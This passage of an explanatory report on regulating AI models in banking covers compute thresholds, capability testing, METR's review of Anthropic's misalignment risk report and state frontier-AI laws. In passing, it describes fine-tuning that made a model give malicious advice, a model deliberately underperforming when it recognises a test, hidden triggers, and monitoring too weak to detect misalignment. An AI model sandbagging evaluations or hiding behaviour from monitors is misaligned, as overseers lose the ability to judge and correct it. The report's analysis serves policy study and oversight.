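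The computing used to train a model is easy to measure before anyone knows what the model can do, but it is only a rough guide to risk. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than about a third of the original computing. Fine-tuning on 6,000 pieces of insecure code made GPT-4o give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. If each piece had 500 tokens, that is 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 4.2 trillion in the example above. A bank could therefore change a model's behaviour drastically without coming near the threshold.

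### What replaces inspection for frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. Nobody can validate one the way an auditor validates a scorecard, so developers and governments rely on capability tests, developers' risk reports and outside reviews.

A capability test checks whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without help. Testers build tasks that require the ability, give the model tools and many attempts, and see how far it gets. Success proves that the model has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because better instructions or tools might have produced a success, and a model that recognised the test might deliberately underperform. Testers also learn little about whether a model would use an ability it has.

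In a risk report, the developer combines such results into an argument that the danger is acceptable. It can argue that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that monitoring and other safeguards would prevent one, or that training has given the model no tendency to try. The capability argument is the easiest to test, but it stops applying when the developer builds a stronger model.

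METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed such an argument in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Because METR's agreement rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, it gives little assurance about the next model, which may be more capable.

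The review also showed that access can change what outsiders conclude. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have reached that conclusion themselves and cannot check it. METR had the expertise and independence that bank regulators' idea of effective challenge calls for, but it had no authority to make Anthropic change anything.

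State laws are starting to make some of these voluntary practices mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and requires them to report such incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

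An audit duty means that a developer can no longer choose to go without review. The value of the audit will depend on what the auditors measure. Checking whether a company ran the tests promised in its safety framework is ordinary audit work. Judging whether those tests could detect a dangerous model is much harder, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's report were about this second question. Auditors could pass a developer on the first question every year without answering the second, which is more important.

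### Rules based on use and rules based on the kind of model

The rules in this section sort the bank's models in different ways:

| Rule | What the rule depends on | Scorecard | Boosted trees for credit | Language model that recommends refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Kind of model | Probably covered | Covered | Excluded |
| US duty to give reasons | Use | Covered | Covered | Covered |
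| EU high-risk duties (from December 2027) | Use, if the system counts as AI | Disputed | Covered | Covered |
| EU general-purpose duties | Generality and training computing | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, through its developer |
| State frontier laws | Training computing or revenue | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the developer is large enough |

One argument for rules based on use is that an applicant loses the same loan whether a scorecard or a language model refused it. The OCC similarly notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes this as a shift of focus from the technologies to how banks use them. Technical categories are also hard to define, since logistic regression is a neural network with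 no hidden layer, and they become outdated quickly, since developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of training compute. If a law exempts simple methods, a lender could keep using an unfair regression because it does not count as AI.

The case for rules based on the kind of model is strongest where the user can't do all the necessary checks. A bank can test a language model on loan applications, but it can't inspect the training data, find a hidden trigger or measure what the model could do outside lending. Only the developer can try, and rules for lenders don't apply to the developer. A fault in one such model can also affect every bank that rents it. Some dangers arise before any approved use. Claude Mythos Preview was skilled at finding security flaws before Anthropic's customers could use it, and a thief who copied such a model could use it without approval.

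SR 26-2 also distinguishes between kinds of model, but it exempts the least understood ones. In the same guidance, the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators state that a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity. The exclusion is defensible, since methods for validating a numerical estimate do not apply directly to open-ended text, and a bank that filled in the old forms for a language model might have learned little. But national banks had no detailed substitute until the OCC's framework in November. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

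The two approaches conflict less than the debate suggests, because use and kind affect different parts of an audit. The use determines how much evidence the bank should need before it relies on a model. A recommendation to refuse a large loan should require at least as much evidence as a decision on a credit card. The kind of model determines what the evidence can be and who has it. The bank holds all the evidence for the scorecard. For the language model, the bank can test recommendations and keep records, but it needs the vendor to report every update and disclose what it knows about the training data. A large bank may be able to get those terms in a contract, but a small one probably can't and would depend on a law that binds the developer directly.
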